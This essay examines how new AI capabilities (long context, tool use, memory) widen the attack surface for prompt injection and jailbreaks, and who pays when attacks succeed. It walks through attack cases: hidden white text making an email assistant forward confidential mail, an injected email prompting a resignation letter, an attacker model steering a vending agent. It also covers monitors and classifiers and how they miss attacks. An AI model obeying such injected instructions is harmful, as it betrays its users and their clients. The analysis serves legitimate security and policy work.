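# New Capabilities as Attack Surface in Frontier AI Releases: Who Bears the Cost and Who Tests

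## How a new feature gives attackers a new way in

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and produces text in reply. The companies that develop these models compete partly on what else each release can do. A new version may read a whole archive at once, operate a web browser, or remember what its user said a week ago. These additions, called capability features, extend what a model can take in, do or retain. The property that makes a feature useful usually also lets attackers exploit it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) acknowledges that the ability of the company's own products to browse, retrieve information and act for a user also opens new ways to manipulate them.

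An assistant that summarises email is a good running example because anyone who knows a user's address can put text into their inbox. In the simplest version, the user pastes one message into a chat window and asks for a summary.

### One sequence of tokens

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For the email assistant, that software combines the system instructions (written by whoever built the assistant), the user's request and the email into one sequence. The model predicts a likely next token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the same arrangement in agents (models that carry out tasks through other software), which generally receive trusted instructions and outside data in one "unified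 input".

Special tokens in the sequence mark where the user's turn begins or where a retrieved document starts. Vendors train models to give system instructions more weight than user requests and to treat retrieved documents as information only. Models learn this ranking in training, but nothing enforces it.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well role labels work inside models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the label for each role, such as user, retrieved content or the model's own reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they ran it on a short conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning passages scored 85% on average as reasoning with correct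 labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text. So the model was relying on the style of the text rather than its label. Those figures come from one conversation in one small open model, though Ye and colleagues found style overriding labels in other models too. For the email assistant, this suggests that a message phrased like a request from the user can pick up some of the user's authority.

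Older systems also mixed commands with data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares the problem in LLMs to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands into the phone. Phone companies fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects something like a name. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance which part of a request is the command, so the database never executes the rest.

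Language models in ordinary use have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps data separate from instructions in a database. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that they may never get one, because a model has no separate categories for data and instructions. The article proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system with its own privileges that an outsider can always manipulate into misusing them. This may be too pessimistic. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a modified architecture that rotates the numerical representation of data tokens, so that from the first layer onward the model has a signal for which tokens are instructions. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training, though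 still well short of what a parameterised query guarantees.

### Text read, actions taken, information kept

The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can read at once. An email assistant with a small window can summarise a message the user picks, while one with a large window can summarise a whole month's correspondence, including attachments. The user then no longer looks at each message before the model does, and every stranger who wrote that month contributes text to the model's input. A long window also gives a hostile user more room for attacks such as many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which the model has already complied with harmful requests.

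Tool use is a model's ability to act through other software, such as a browser, an email account or a code terminal. The model writes a command in an agreed format, and the surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the token sequence. The worst a hostile email can do to a model without tools is corrupt its summary of the email, perhaps by slipping in a link for the user to click, but when the model has tools, the email can lead directly to an action. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks for draft replies to meeting requests. One message in the inbox, apparently from a supplier, contains white text on a white background, which the user can't see but the model reads normally. The text is an instruction to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. If the assistant complies,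 the user still gets the drafts and may not notice that any emails were forwarded.

The success rate of such an attack varies widely with the model, the protections around it and the attacker's persistence. The exposure follows from the design and grows with each added tool. An assistant that can also open web pages will read advertisements and embedded documents written by people unknown to both the user and the vendor.

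Memory is information that a system stores in one session and feeds back to the model in later ones. Suppose an email states that a supplier has changed banks, and the assistant saves the new account number as a fact about that supplier. The user deletes the email, then a month later asks for help paying an invoice. The stored note returns to the model's input without the suspicious message around it. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, noted that an attacker could persist across sessions by getting an injection copied into memory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, adds that an agent can keep acting on a false premise long after its source is gone.

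Each feature makes the others more dangerous. A longer context window lets in more text from strangers, tools let the model act on some of that text, and memory carries it into sessions where the original message is no longer present.

### Jailbreaks and injections

Two different attacks exploit these features, and people often call them by the same name. Suppose the owner of the email assistant asks it for a convincing fraudulent message in a colleague's style. The assistant refuses at first, but writes it after the owner falsely claims it is for staff training. This is a jailbreak, an input a user gives a model that gets it to break its own safety rules. The user is the attacker, and the victim is whoever receives the message.

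The white text in the supplier's email is an indirect prompt injection. In this attack, a third party hides instructions in content that a model reads, to make the model act against its user. The victim here is the user, who only asked for help with email. Greshake and colleagues named the attack, and observed that prompt injection had until then mostly meant people attacking their own copy of a model. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer the Bing chatbot in Microsoft Edge's sidebar when the user had allowed it to read the page.

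Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking somewhat differently. For Willison, jailbreaking subverts the safety rules built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted instructions to untrusted text. By that definition, a user who types hostile text into a company's chatbot can also be carrying out prompt injection, a case the Frontier Model Forum calls direct prompt injection. Who attacks whom matters more than this definition for deciding who should pay. A vendor can suspend a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but the sender of a poisoned email may have no account to suspend, and the person whose account was used for the theft needs help.

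These attacks often share a mechanism. A user can imitate system instructions, and text on a web page can imitate a user's message. Ye and colleagues describe both as cases in which text from a source with little authority is treated as if it had the authority of another.

### Measuring an attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can feed input to it or get something out of it. The term is older than language models. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) proposed comparing versions of a program by counting the opportunities each offers an attacker, instead of the usual practice of counting bugs. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing later turned the idea into a systematic measure, and *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software* (Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing) applied it to a product from the software company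 SAP.

The measure covers three sorts of resource:

- Entry and exit points are the pieces of a program that receive data from outside or send data out.
- Channels are the connections through which outsiders reach the program, such as a network socket.
- Untrusted data items are stored things, like files or database records, that the program reads or writes and that an attacker may be able to reach as well.

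Each resource then gets a weight equal to the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort of gaining access to it. The measurement consists of three totals, one for the weights in each group.

For the SAP product, an input that a caller supplies directly counted 35 towards damage potential, data from the product's own store 18, and data from another system 1. An entry point with two direct inputs and three calls to another system therefore has a damage potential of 2 × 35 + 3 × 1 = 73. If it belongs to a public interface, effort counts as 1 and the entry point contributes 73 to the total. If only internal components can call it, effort counts as 18 and it contributes 73 / 18, or about 4.

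Manadhata and colleagues measured the attack surface of three successive versions of one SAP component and got 4,649, 4,687 and 5,298. The second and third versions both added features. The third also moved one public interface behind internal access, which would have shrunk the attack surface on its own, but the new features outweighed it. The measurements didn't count bugs, so they would have been the same even if every feature had worked perfectly.

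In ordinary software, a larger attack surface matters because the code behind it probably has undiscovered flaws. It matters even more with a language model, because every entry point is weak from the start, since any text that reaches the model may act as an instruction. The email assistant can forward confidential messages to a thief without any bug in its sending function.

The measure applies to the assistant fairly well, with a few adjustments. The function that fetches mail is an entry point, the one that sends mail is an exit point, and the memory store is an untrusted data item. The attacker needs almost no effort, because sending someone an email requires no access rights. SAP's weights would mislead, because they put data from other systems at the bottom of the scale, and that data is where an assistant's injected instructions come from. The measure fits a longer context window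 least well, since the longer window may add no entry point and only let more data through an existing one.

Adding up separate weights also misses the risk from combinations. In OpenAI's analysis, an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An assistant that reads mail from strangers but can't send anything leaks little, and so does one that can send mail but reads only what its user types. An assistant that can both read mail from strangers and send mail can leak confidential messages to an attacker.

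Coding assistants show how quickly the attack surface can grow. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) sorts them into generations. From 2020 to 2022, assistants suggested the next lines of code, and an attacker could do little beyond poisoning their training data or manipulating their output. Chat-based assistants were also open to direct prompt injection. Since 2024, assistants have read files, executed commands and browsed the web, and nearly everything they read is a possible way in.

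### Who decides and who pays

Five parties recur in disputes over these attacks. The vendor develops and releases the model or AI product. The deployer is an organisation that builds it into its own service or work, such as an accounting firm that connects the email assistant to its staff's inboxes. The user is the accountant who asks for the summary. Third parties are the other people whose messages or data pass through the system, here mainly the firm's clients. The attacker may be a user, as in a jailbreak, or a third party, as in an indirect injection. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds suppliers of tools and other components, insiders, and people with access to the network or to the user's device.

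Suppose an email with injected instructions makes a firm's AI assistant send a client's tax records to a criminal. The vendor chose to ship an assistant that could both read and send mail, and the firm chose to switch it on, but the client, who made neither decision, bears the loss. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. If the firm compensates the client, the cost is still external to the vendor unless a contract or a court makes the vendor pay. The vendor does bear some of the cost through lost customers and bad publicity, but how much is disputed.

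One response is to make vendors pay for attacks on the features they ship, on the theory that this will make them work harder to prevent harm. Another is to release features and harden them in use, treating prompt injection as OpenAI does, as a long-term problem like online scams, which defenders have to keep countering as they change. Others would withhold dangerous combinations of capabilities. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, endorses Meta's rule that no unsupervised agent should do all three of these in one session: handle untrusted input, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. Which response is right depends largely on how much each feature weakens a model's defences, who has paid for attacks so far, whether liability would change what vendors build and test, and whether testing before release finds what attackers later find.

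## The case that vendors ship the risk and others pay

The argument for making AI vendors pay for attacks on their products comes from economists of computer security, who developed it for ordinary software. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed insecurity on bad incentives at least as much as on bad technology. Trouble is likely whenever the party able to protect a system isn't the one who suffers when it fails. Many people date the field of security economics from this paper, according to Anderson's later history, *Security Economics*. The EU has since based policy on some of the field's studies.

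Anderson's first example was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Yet banks in those countries spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), attribute this to moral hazard, the carelessness of people who don't bear the consequences of their mistakes. British bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became lazy.

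A comparison of a few countries can't rule out other causes, but it suggests that a large security budget is weak evidence of good protection. An AI vendor could spend heavily on preventing attacks that embarrass it while neglecting attacks that steal from its users.

Users also have little incentive to protect others. The economist Hal Varian pointed out that people who would pay $100 to protect their own computer would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon. According to the survey *Information Security Economics*, Camp and Wolfram compared such insecure machines to air pollution and proposed tradable credits for vulnerabilities, modeled on carbon credits. An accounting firm with an AI email assistant is in a similar position, because much of what a thief could take from its inbox belongs to clients.

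### The race to market

Anderson lists three features of information markets that reward haste. A product is worth more to each user when more people use it, the first copy is expensive while later copies cost almost nothing, and switching products is costly for customers. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant company, so releasing a product early can matter more than making it secure. Anderson calls the resulting attitude, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", perfectly rational.

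A new platform also needs other companies to build on it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson and Moore observe that platform vendors commonly ignore security while building market share, then add excessive security to lock their customers in.

AI models fit this account only partly. Chat alone creates little lock-in, because anyone can take a question from one chatbot to another in seconds. Capability features probably create more, since an assistant that is connected to a firm's mail, calendar and accounts and holds two years of notes on its clients would be inconvenient to replace. If so, the features that enlarge the attack surface also make customers less likely to leave, and a vendor has a strong reason to ship them before a rival does.

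Competition could still favour the most secure vendor if buyers could identify it. Anderson borrows the economist George Akerlof's example of a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000, but nobody sells a good car at that price. Once buyers notice they are getting only bad cars, the price falls to $1,000.

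Software buyers can't see how secure a product is, so they have no reason to pay extra for security. Anderson and Moore add that the vendor often doesn't know either. That seems especially likely with AI. An accountant can judge an assistant's summaries in a few minutes but has no easy way to find out how it would respond to a hostile email. The vendor knows only how it responded to the hostile emails in its tests.

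The usual remedy is independent evaluation, but Anderson thought it mattered who paid for it. Under the Orange Book, the American government evaluated products it was going to rely on itself. Under a later European scheme, and then the international Common Criteria, the vendor hired a commercial laboratory, which encouraged vendors to shop around for the one that would ask the fewest questions. Laboratories needed a licence, which they could in theory lose for cutting corners, but the Common Criteria approach had never proved satisfactory in the half-dozen or so disputed cases Anderson had worked on. Disputed cases naturally include the worst ones, but an AI vendor choosing outsiders to test its next model has the same incentive to pick lenient evaluators.

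### Selling first and fixing later

Early release is easier to defend if the vendor can repair the product afterwards. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents an economic model of that choice. Writing a software patch costs about the same whether a thousand customers need it or a million, while the maker of a physical product has to repair each one. A software vendor with a large market therefore gains by releasing a buggier product early and fixing it later. The better the vendor is at patching, the earlier it can release. When two companies compete, the one with the more valuable product enters earlier than a monopolist would and with more bugs, but it also invests more in fixing them.

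Despite its title, *Sell First, Fix Later* finds in both the working paper and the 2006 version that a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Customers benefit from having a useful product sooner, even a flawed one, so releasing quickly doesn't by itself show that a vendor is shifting risk onto others.

To support that charge, critics need to show harm to someone outside the sale. A client whose tax records leak through an accounting firm's assistant had no say in the release date, and the best date would be later if that loss were counted. Critics can also question whether "fix later" works as well for AI as for other software. A good patch removes a bug, whereas training a model to resist an injection usually just makes the attack less likely to succeed.

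### Features that buyers want until they use them

Vendors keep adding features partly because features sell. *Feature Fatigue* (Thompson, Hamilton and Rust, 2005) reports three studies with web-based products. In the first, both experts and novices expected products with more features to be harder to use but still tended to choose them. In the second, extra features made the product seem less usable even though participants had picked the features themselves. The third compared participants' opinions before and after they used a product with few, some or many features. Afterward, they gave more weight to how easy the product was to use and less to how much it could do.

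*Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study in which participants initially leaned towards a digital video player with 21 features over one with seven. *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (2006), published by the Robert H. Smith School of Business at the researchers' university, reports that 66% preferred the model with the most features before use. In a later study, 56% preferred a simpler one after trying the products. Because these figures come from separate studies, they don't show how many individuals changed their minds.

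Thompson and colleagues concluded that a company that chooses its number of features to maximize first-time sales will include too many, and may lose money over the life of each customer. Gadget makers therefore have some reason to hold back, since too many features annoy customers. AI companies may lack that reason. An assistant that gains a web browser has the same text box as before, whereas a video player with 21 features has a crowded menu, so AI users may never find an added feature burdensome. If so, they would keep the preference for more features that gadget buyers lose with use, but this is a guess, since the experiments didn't involve AI.

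A feature can create exposure even if no one uses it. Manadhata and colleagues' measure counts an entry point that outsiders can reach, however few customers use it. AI features switched on by default raise the same problem. If an email assistant comes with memory turned on, an attacker may be able to plant false bank details in its notes for an accountant who never asked it to remember anything. If memory were off by default, the attacker could plant them only for customers who had chosen to turn it on.

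Features also make a product more complex, which security engineers, Schneier among them, have long regarded as an enemy of security. Anderson gives an arithmetical reason. Imagine a large program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to hit on average. An attacker who puts in 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but those are only 1% of the total, so the attacker's bug is probably still there. (Anderson's text has the defender finding 100,000 bugs, or 10%, which doesn't follow from the other numbers. The correct figures make the point more strongly.)

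Anderson mentions that defenders can improve their odds by finding one fix that removes many bugs at once, or by making the critical part of the system small enough to search completely. Switching off features a customer doesn't need is a modest version of the second approach.

### How long would a vendor test?

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much the vendor's share of the harm could matter. It is not an estimate for any real product.

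A vendor has finished an AI assistant and must decide how many weeks, t, to test it before release. Each week costs c. Without testing, attacks would cause expected harm H. Each week of testing removes a fixed proportion of the remaining harm, so after t weeks the expected harm is H × exp(−at), where a higher a means more productive testing. The vendor bears a share s of the harm, and users, clients and others bear the rest.

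The vendor wants to minimise its own total cost, which is ct + sH × exp(−at). It should continue until one more week would cost as much as it saves the vendor, or c = asH × exp(−at). Solving for t gives

t = (1/a) × ln(asH/c)

and the harm left at that point is c/(as).

Suppose H is $50 million, c is $1 million and a is 0.5, so that each week of testing removes about 39% of the remaining harm. The vendor's choice then depends on s as follows.

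| Vendor's share of harm | Weeks of testing | Harm left | Vendor's part of that harm | Testing cost plus all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.4 | $2m | $2m | $8.4m |
| 50% | 5.1 | $4m | $2m | $9.1m |
| 10% | 1.8 | $20m | $2m | $21.8m |
| 4% | 0 | $50m | $2m | $50m |

A vendor that bears 10% of the harm stops testing after less than two weeks. If it tested for 6.4 weeks, it would be about $2.8 million worse off, while everyone else would be $16.2 million better off. A vendor that bears 4% or less doesn't test at all.

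The vendor's own expected loss is the same in every row. A vendor that looked only at its own losses from attacks would see nothing wrong in the bottom row, even though its customers and their clients would lose $48 million.

Competition reduces testing further. Suppose each week of delay also costs the vendor $4 million in business that goes to rivals, which raises c to $5 million. Even a vendor that bears all the harm now tests for only 3.2 weeks and leaves $10 million of harm, and one that bears 10% does no testing. The vendor counts the $4 million as a cost, although society doesn't lose it because a rival gets it.

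The model leaves out the benefit users get from having the assistant sooner, which made earlier release better for society in *Sell First, Fix Later*. It also assumes that the vendor can't patch the product after release, drop a dangerous feature or start with a small group of customers, and that attackers don't respond to the testing. Real attackers would look for whatever the testers missed, so the harm might level off well above zero as testing increased. Deployers and users take no precautions in the model either, so it doesn't capture the risk that they might become as careless as the British banks if the vendor paid for everything.

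Bearing more of the cost of defects doesn't always make a vendor delay release. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) compares a vendor that runs its software for customers online, as the makers of the big chatbots do, with one whose customers run the software themselves. Although the online vendor bears more of the cost of defects, in the paper's model it releases earlier, with more defects, patches a smaller proportion of them, and makes more profit. Running the software online also changes the vendor's business in other ways, and those changes can outweigh the incentive to wait.

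### When other companies build on the model

AI often reaches users through a deployer rather than directly from the vendor. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market with one vendor and several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use chatbots to deal with customers. If an agency's chatbot gave a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation would suffer. In the main version of the model, the vendor bears none of that harm directly.

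Events happen in four steps:

1. The vendor decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each deployer bargains with the vendor over the fee for access.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

More training data reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. The vendor's training helps every deployer, but it suits each deployer's work less well than training on that deployer's own data would.

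The vendor has some reason to invest in safety even though accidents cost it nothing, because deployers will pay more for a safer model. It may still invest too little, since it pays the whole cost of its safety work but bargaining gives it only part of the value. In a rough illustration using Tsoy's formulas, a vendor has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription, and needs four times as much data to double the useful effect of its training. If deployers also do some training, the vendor collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. It invests still less if it charges by the token.

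Deployers, by contrast, invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. With five deployers selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each one gains about 2.3 times as much from cutting its own costs as the industry does. This investment isn't necessarily too high for the public, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

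As long as deployers do any safety training of their own, they make up exactly for whatever the vendor leaves out. The final products are just as safe, but each deployer pays for work the vendor could have done once for all of them. A less careful vendor makes the final products less safe only when deployers have stopped adding safety training.

Deployers probably couldn't make up the difference for prompt injection. An accounting firm can limit which inboxes its assistant reads, but it usually can't retrain the model to tell a client's email from an instruction. Tsoy's assumptions also fit accidents better than attacks. Tsoy assumes that the accident rate falls smoothly as training data grows, which may be reasonable for bad legal advice but is much less so when an attacker is hunting for the remaining weak spots. Tsoy also excludes catastrophes and assumes that all deployers are alike and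 that AI doesn't save any of them enough money to drive the others out of business.

### Failures that look like good work

Bad legal advice produces an angry customer, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are more concerned with AI failures that look like successes. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) They argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling quickly, while the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time. People first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds, but longer and more important jobs take longer to check.

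A company will skip the check if checking would cost more than the company itself expects to lose from a failure. If other people would bear most of the loss, skipping the check can be profitable even when it makes society worse off. Catalini and colleagues call this harm a "Trojan Horse" externality. Unlike factory smoke, it looks just like useful output. One of their examples is a program that passes all its tests but contains a security hole deep in the software it depends on.

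Catalini and colleagues measure the externality by multiplying the amount of work AI agents do, the share of it that nobody can afford to verify, and how far the agents have drifted from what people want. In a made-up example, if agents do 10,000 hours of work, people can't afford to verify 40% of it, and the drift is 5%, the externality is 200 hours of work that only appears useful. Having another AI check the work is cheap, but Catalini and colleagues expect it to give false confidence, because similar models tend to miss the same errors.

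The externality Catalini and colleagues describe doesn't need an attacker, since the agents go wrong by themselves. But a hijacked email assistant that still delivers the drafts its user asked for produces much the same result. An attacker may do more damage than random drift by targeting whatever the user is least likely to check. This argument is theoretical and depends on checking remaining expensive. Catalini and colleagues accept that enough investment in verification could keep the problem under control.

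### Reputation and corporate buyers

Vendors can reply that the market already punishes them for insecure products. Some evidence from ordinary software supports this. Anderson and Moore cite research showing that vendors fixed flaws faster when somebody made them public, although the number of attacks also rose. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) studied flaws that several vendors' products shared and found that competition affected how long a vendor took to patch. Tsoy's model also supports the reply, because the vendor in it invests in safety purely to earn higher fees.

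A large customer, such as a bank or hospital, can run its own tests, insist on a contract that makes the vendor pay for certain losses, or refuse to connect its email until it is satisfied. Losing one such customer could hurt a vendor more than losing thousands of individual subscribers, and any protection the vendor builds for that customer may end up in the product everyone else uses.

This pressure works best on failures that customers notice and can trace to the vendor. A firm whose client records leak may never learn that its assistant sent them. Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know to be inferior from big-name suppliers, because they are unlikely to be fired for it. A contract between a vendor and an accounting firm protects the firm's clients only to the extent that the firm expects to pay for their losses. The banks that had blamed their customers for cash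 machine fraud lost their complacency only after epidemics of fraud.

Reputation can be effective without making vendors bear the whole cost. In the testing model, a vendor that bears half the harm tests for 5.1 weeks instead of 6.4, and the total cost to society is only about 7% higher than if it bore all of it. If contracts and lost business already bring an AI vendor's share to around half, making it pay for the rest would achieve little. If the share is only a tenth, the total cost is more than two and a half times as high. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the size of that share, and the best evidence is who has paid after real attacks.

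## The case for releasing features and hardening them in use

No major vendor promises an agent that attackers can't hijack. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) describes prompt injection as "currently unsolved". The vendors argue that people are better off using agents now, with protections that keep improving, than waiting indefinitely for safe ones.

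### What waiting would cost

An email assistant that read only approved senders and asked before every action would be hard to hijack, but it would do little for an accounting firm whose new clients write in by email. In comments to CAISI, Anthropic (2026) argues that people who must approve every action might as well do the task themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business users who let its coding agent work without asking permission at each step ship about 25% more code changes. The mode may account for only part of that difference, since keen users may have switched first.

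Anthropic also warns that heavy restrictions would give an advantage to companies and countries that care less about security. This may be true, but any vendor can say the same about its rivals, and such claims sustain the race to market that Anderson describes.

The vendors also doubt that waiting would produce a complete fix. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's AI browser, concludes that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that a company can't solve it and move on.

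In 2025 outside researchers reported an attack disguised as a routine email about a company reorganisation. The email told an AI assistant that it had authority to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance" system. The attack worked half the time in testing. Filters usually miss such emails, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie. OpenAI therefore suggests treating an agent like a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds because it expects some callers to fool the worker.

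The Decoder, in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, called the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading, because scams exploit human inattention and trust, which training can improve, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI has to fix. The Decoder is right about the cause. A trick that works on one copy of a model will also probably work on the rest, whereas people fall for different lies. But OpenAI's design advice still holds, because a cap on refunds limits the loss whatever caused the mistake. The comparison doesn't settle who should pay for that loss, and British and American banks answered that question differently for cash machine fraud.

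### What vendors learn from release

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which announced a browser extension in August 2025, gives the usual reason for testing on real users, which is that internal tests can't reproduce what people ask for, which sites they visit or how hostile content turns up. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had defended the launch of ChatGPT agent as a way to "begin learning from contact with reality", as The Decoder reported.

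The evidence that early release teaches vendors about users' behaviour is better than the evidence that it teaches them about attacks. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as newcomers, but also interrupt the agent more. A designer working from theory would probably have guessed both wrong. But the threats Anthropic lists in the same comments come from its own research and testing, not from incidents, and it thought most criminals still made more money from phishing and ransomware. According to SecurityWeek, Google searched public websites for injections and found pranks, search engine tricks and attempts to keep AI agents away, along with some malicious attacks. OpenAI discovered attack strategies in its own laboratory that neither its human testers nor outside reports had found. Early release may therefore teach vendors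 less about attackers than they suggest, at least until agents are profitable enough to attack.

Vendors can quickly apply whatever they learn. People who run software on their own computers have to install each patch, but a vendor can update a hosted model for everyone at once. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it had trained a new version of the Atlas agent in response to a new class of injections and had already rolled it out to all users. Some fixes don't need retraining. Gavish describes a central policy engine that lets Google's staff change settings, such as which tools an agent may use one after another.

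### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI found those injections with a language model it had trained to attack the Atlas agent. The training used reinforcement learning, which has a model make many attempts and strengthens whatever led to success. Before settling on an injection, the attacker sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage. In one test, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

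OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker, trained through self-play, in which the attacker and a collection of defending models train against each other. Each exercise fixes what GPT-Red controls and what counts as success. For example, it might control the body of one email and succeed if the defender forwards a confidential file. GPT-Red writes the injection, and the defender gets an ordinary task that involves reading the email. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

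The defender's reward needs both parts. A model rewarded only for resisting could win every time by refusing to open any mail.

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write injections for the training of GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red in-house because criminals could use it. GPT-Red's attacks also work on systems outside its training. After practising on a simulation, it got a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

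It is harder to know how well the defenders would do against other attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it had trained against GPT-Red. A person might try something that GPT-Red never tried.

### Checking what the agent reads and does

Some attacks will still work on the model, so vendors surround it with safeguards. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two. One is a probe that scans files, web pages and other tool results before they reach the agent. If a passage looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe leaves the passage in place but adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and stick to the user's request.

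The second safeguard is an action classifier, a separate model that checks risky actions before the software executes them. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower check with written reasoning. The slower check cut false alarms on ordinary work from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in a small sample of actions where Claude overstepped its instructions with no attacker involved, it also raised the share let through from 6.6% to 17%. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

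The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the documents the agent has read or the agent's explanations, so a hostile email can't give it instructions and a hijacked agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a similar "critic" for Google's browser agent. The critic receives only basic data about each proposed action, with no unfiltered web content, and can veto the action.

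Keeping hostile text away from the second check is meant to make the two safeguards miss different attacks. As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers send 1,000 injected emails, and an attack fails if either safeguard catches it. The probe misses 100 of the emails, and the classifier, tested separately, also misses 100.

If the probe's and classifier's misses are unrelated, the classifier stops 90 of the 100 emails that get past the probe, and 10 attacks succeed. But the emails that get past the probe may be the most plausible ones, and plausible emails lead to plausible actions. The classifier might then miss 60 of those 100 and only 40 of the other 900. Tested alone, it would still miss 100 of the 1,000, but 60 attacks would succeed. If it missed the same 100 as the probe, it would stop none of the attacks that got past the probe.

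Persistent attackers gain even more from the overlap. If each email has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 20 has about an 18% chance of getting at least one through. If each has a 6% chance, that rises to 71%. Separate scores for a probe and a classifier are therefore weak evidence of how well they work together.

Anthropic's design should reduce the overlap but can't remove it. Suppose an accountant asks the assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice, and a fake email supplies a new account number. The user did ask for the payment, and the classifier can't detect where the number came from because it never receives the email. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback of withholding tool results. The classifier is also one of Anthropic's models, just as Google's critic is one of Google's. Catalini and colleagues expect similar models to miss the same errors.

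Fixed limits fail in a different way, because they don't depend on a model's judgment. Chrome lets the agent open only known, public web addresses, because an address that a model makes up could carry stolen data to whoever runs the site. However convincing the email was, a payment cap would stop a large theft but not a small one. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining fixed controls with controls that rely on a model's reasoning.

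### Starting with a few users

Anthropic first offered Claude for Chrome to 1,000 subscribers from a waiting list. It asked for people without sensitive setups and blocked the extension from financial sites. It opened the extension to everyone on its expensive Max plan only after improving its safeguards, and even then it called a 1% attack success rate a "meaningful risk". It later extended access to all paying users.

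Vendors can also hold back parts of a product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with memory switched off, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. Google planned two lists of websites for each task in Chrome, one of sites the agent could read and one of sites where it could also click and type. It shipped a simpler version with a single list and expected to adjust the limits once it saw how they interfered with people's work.

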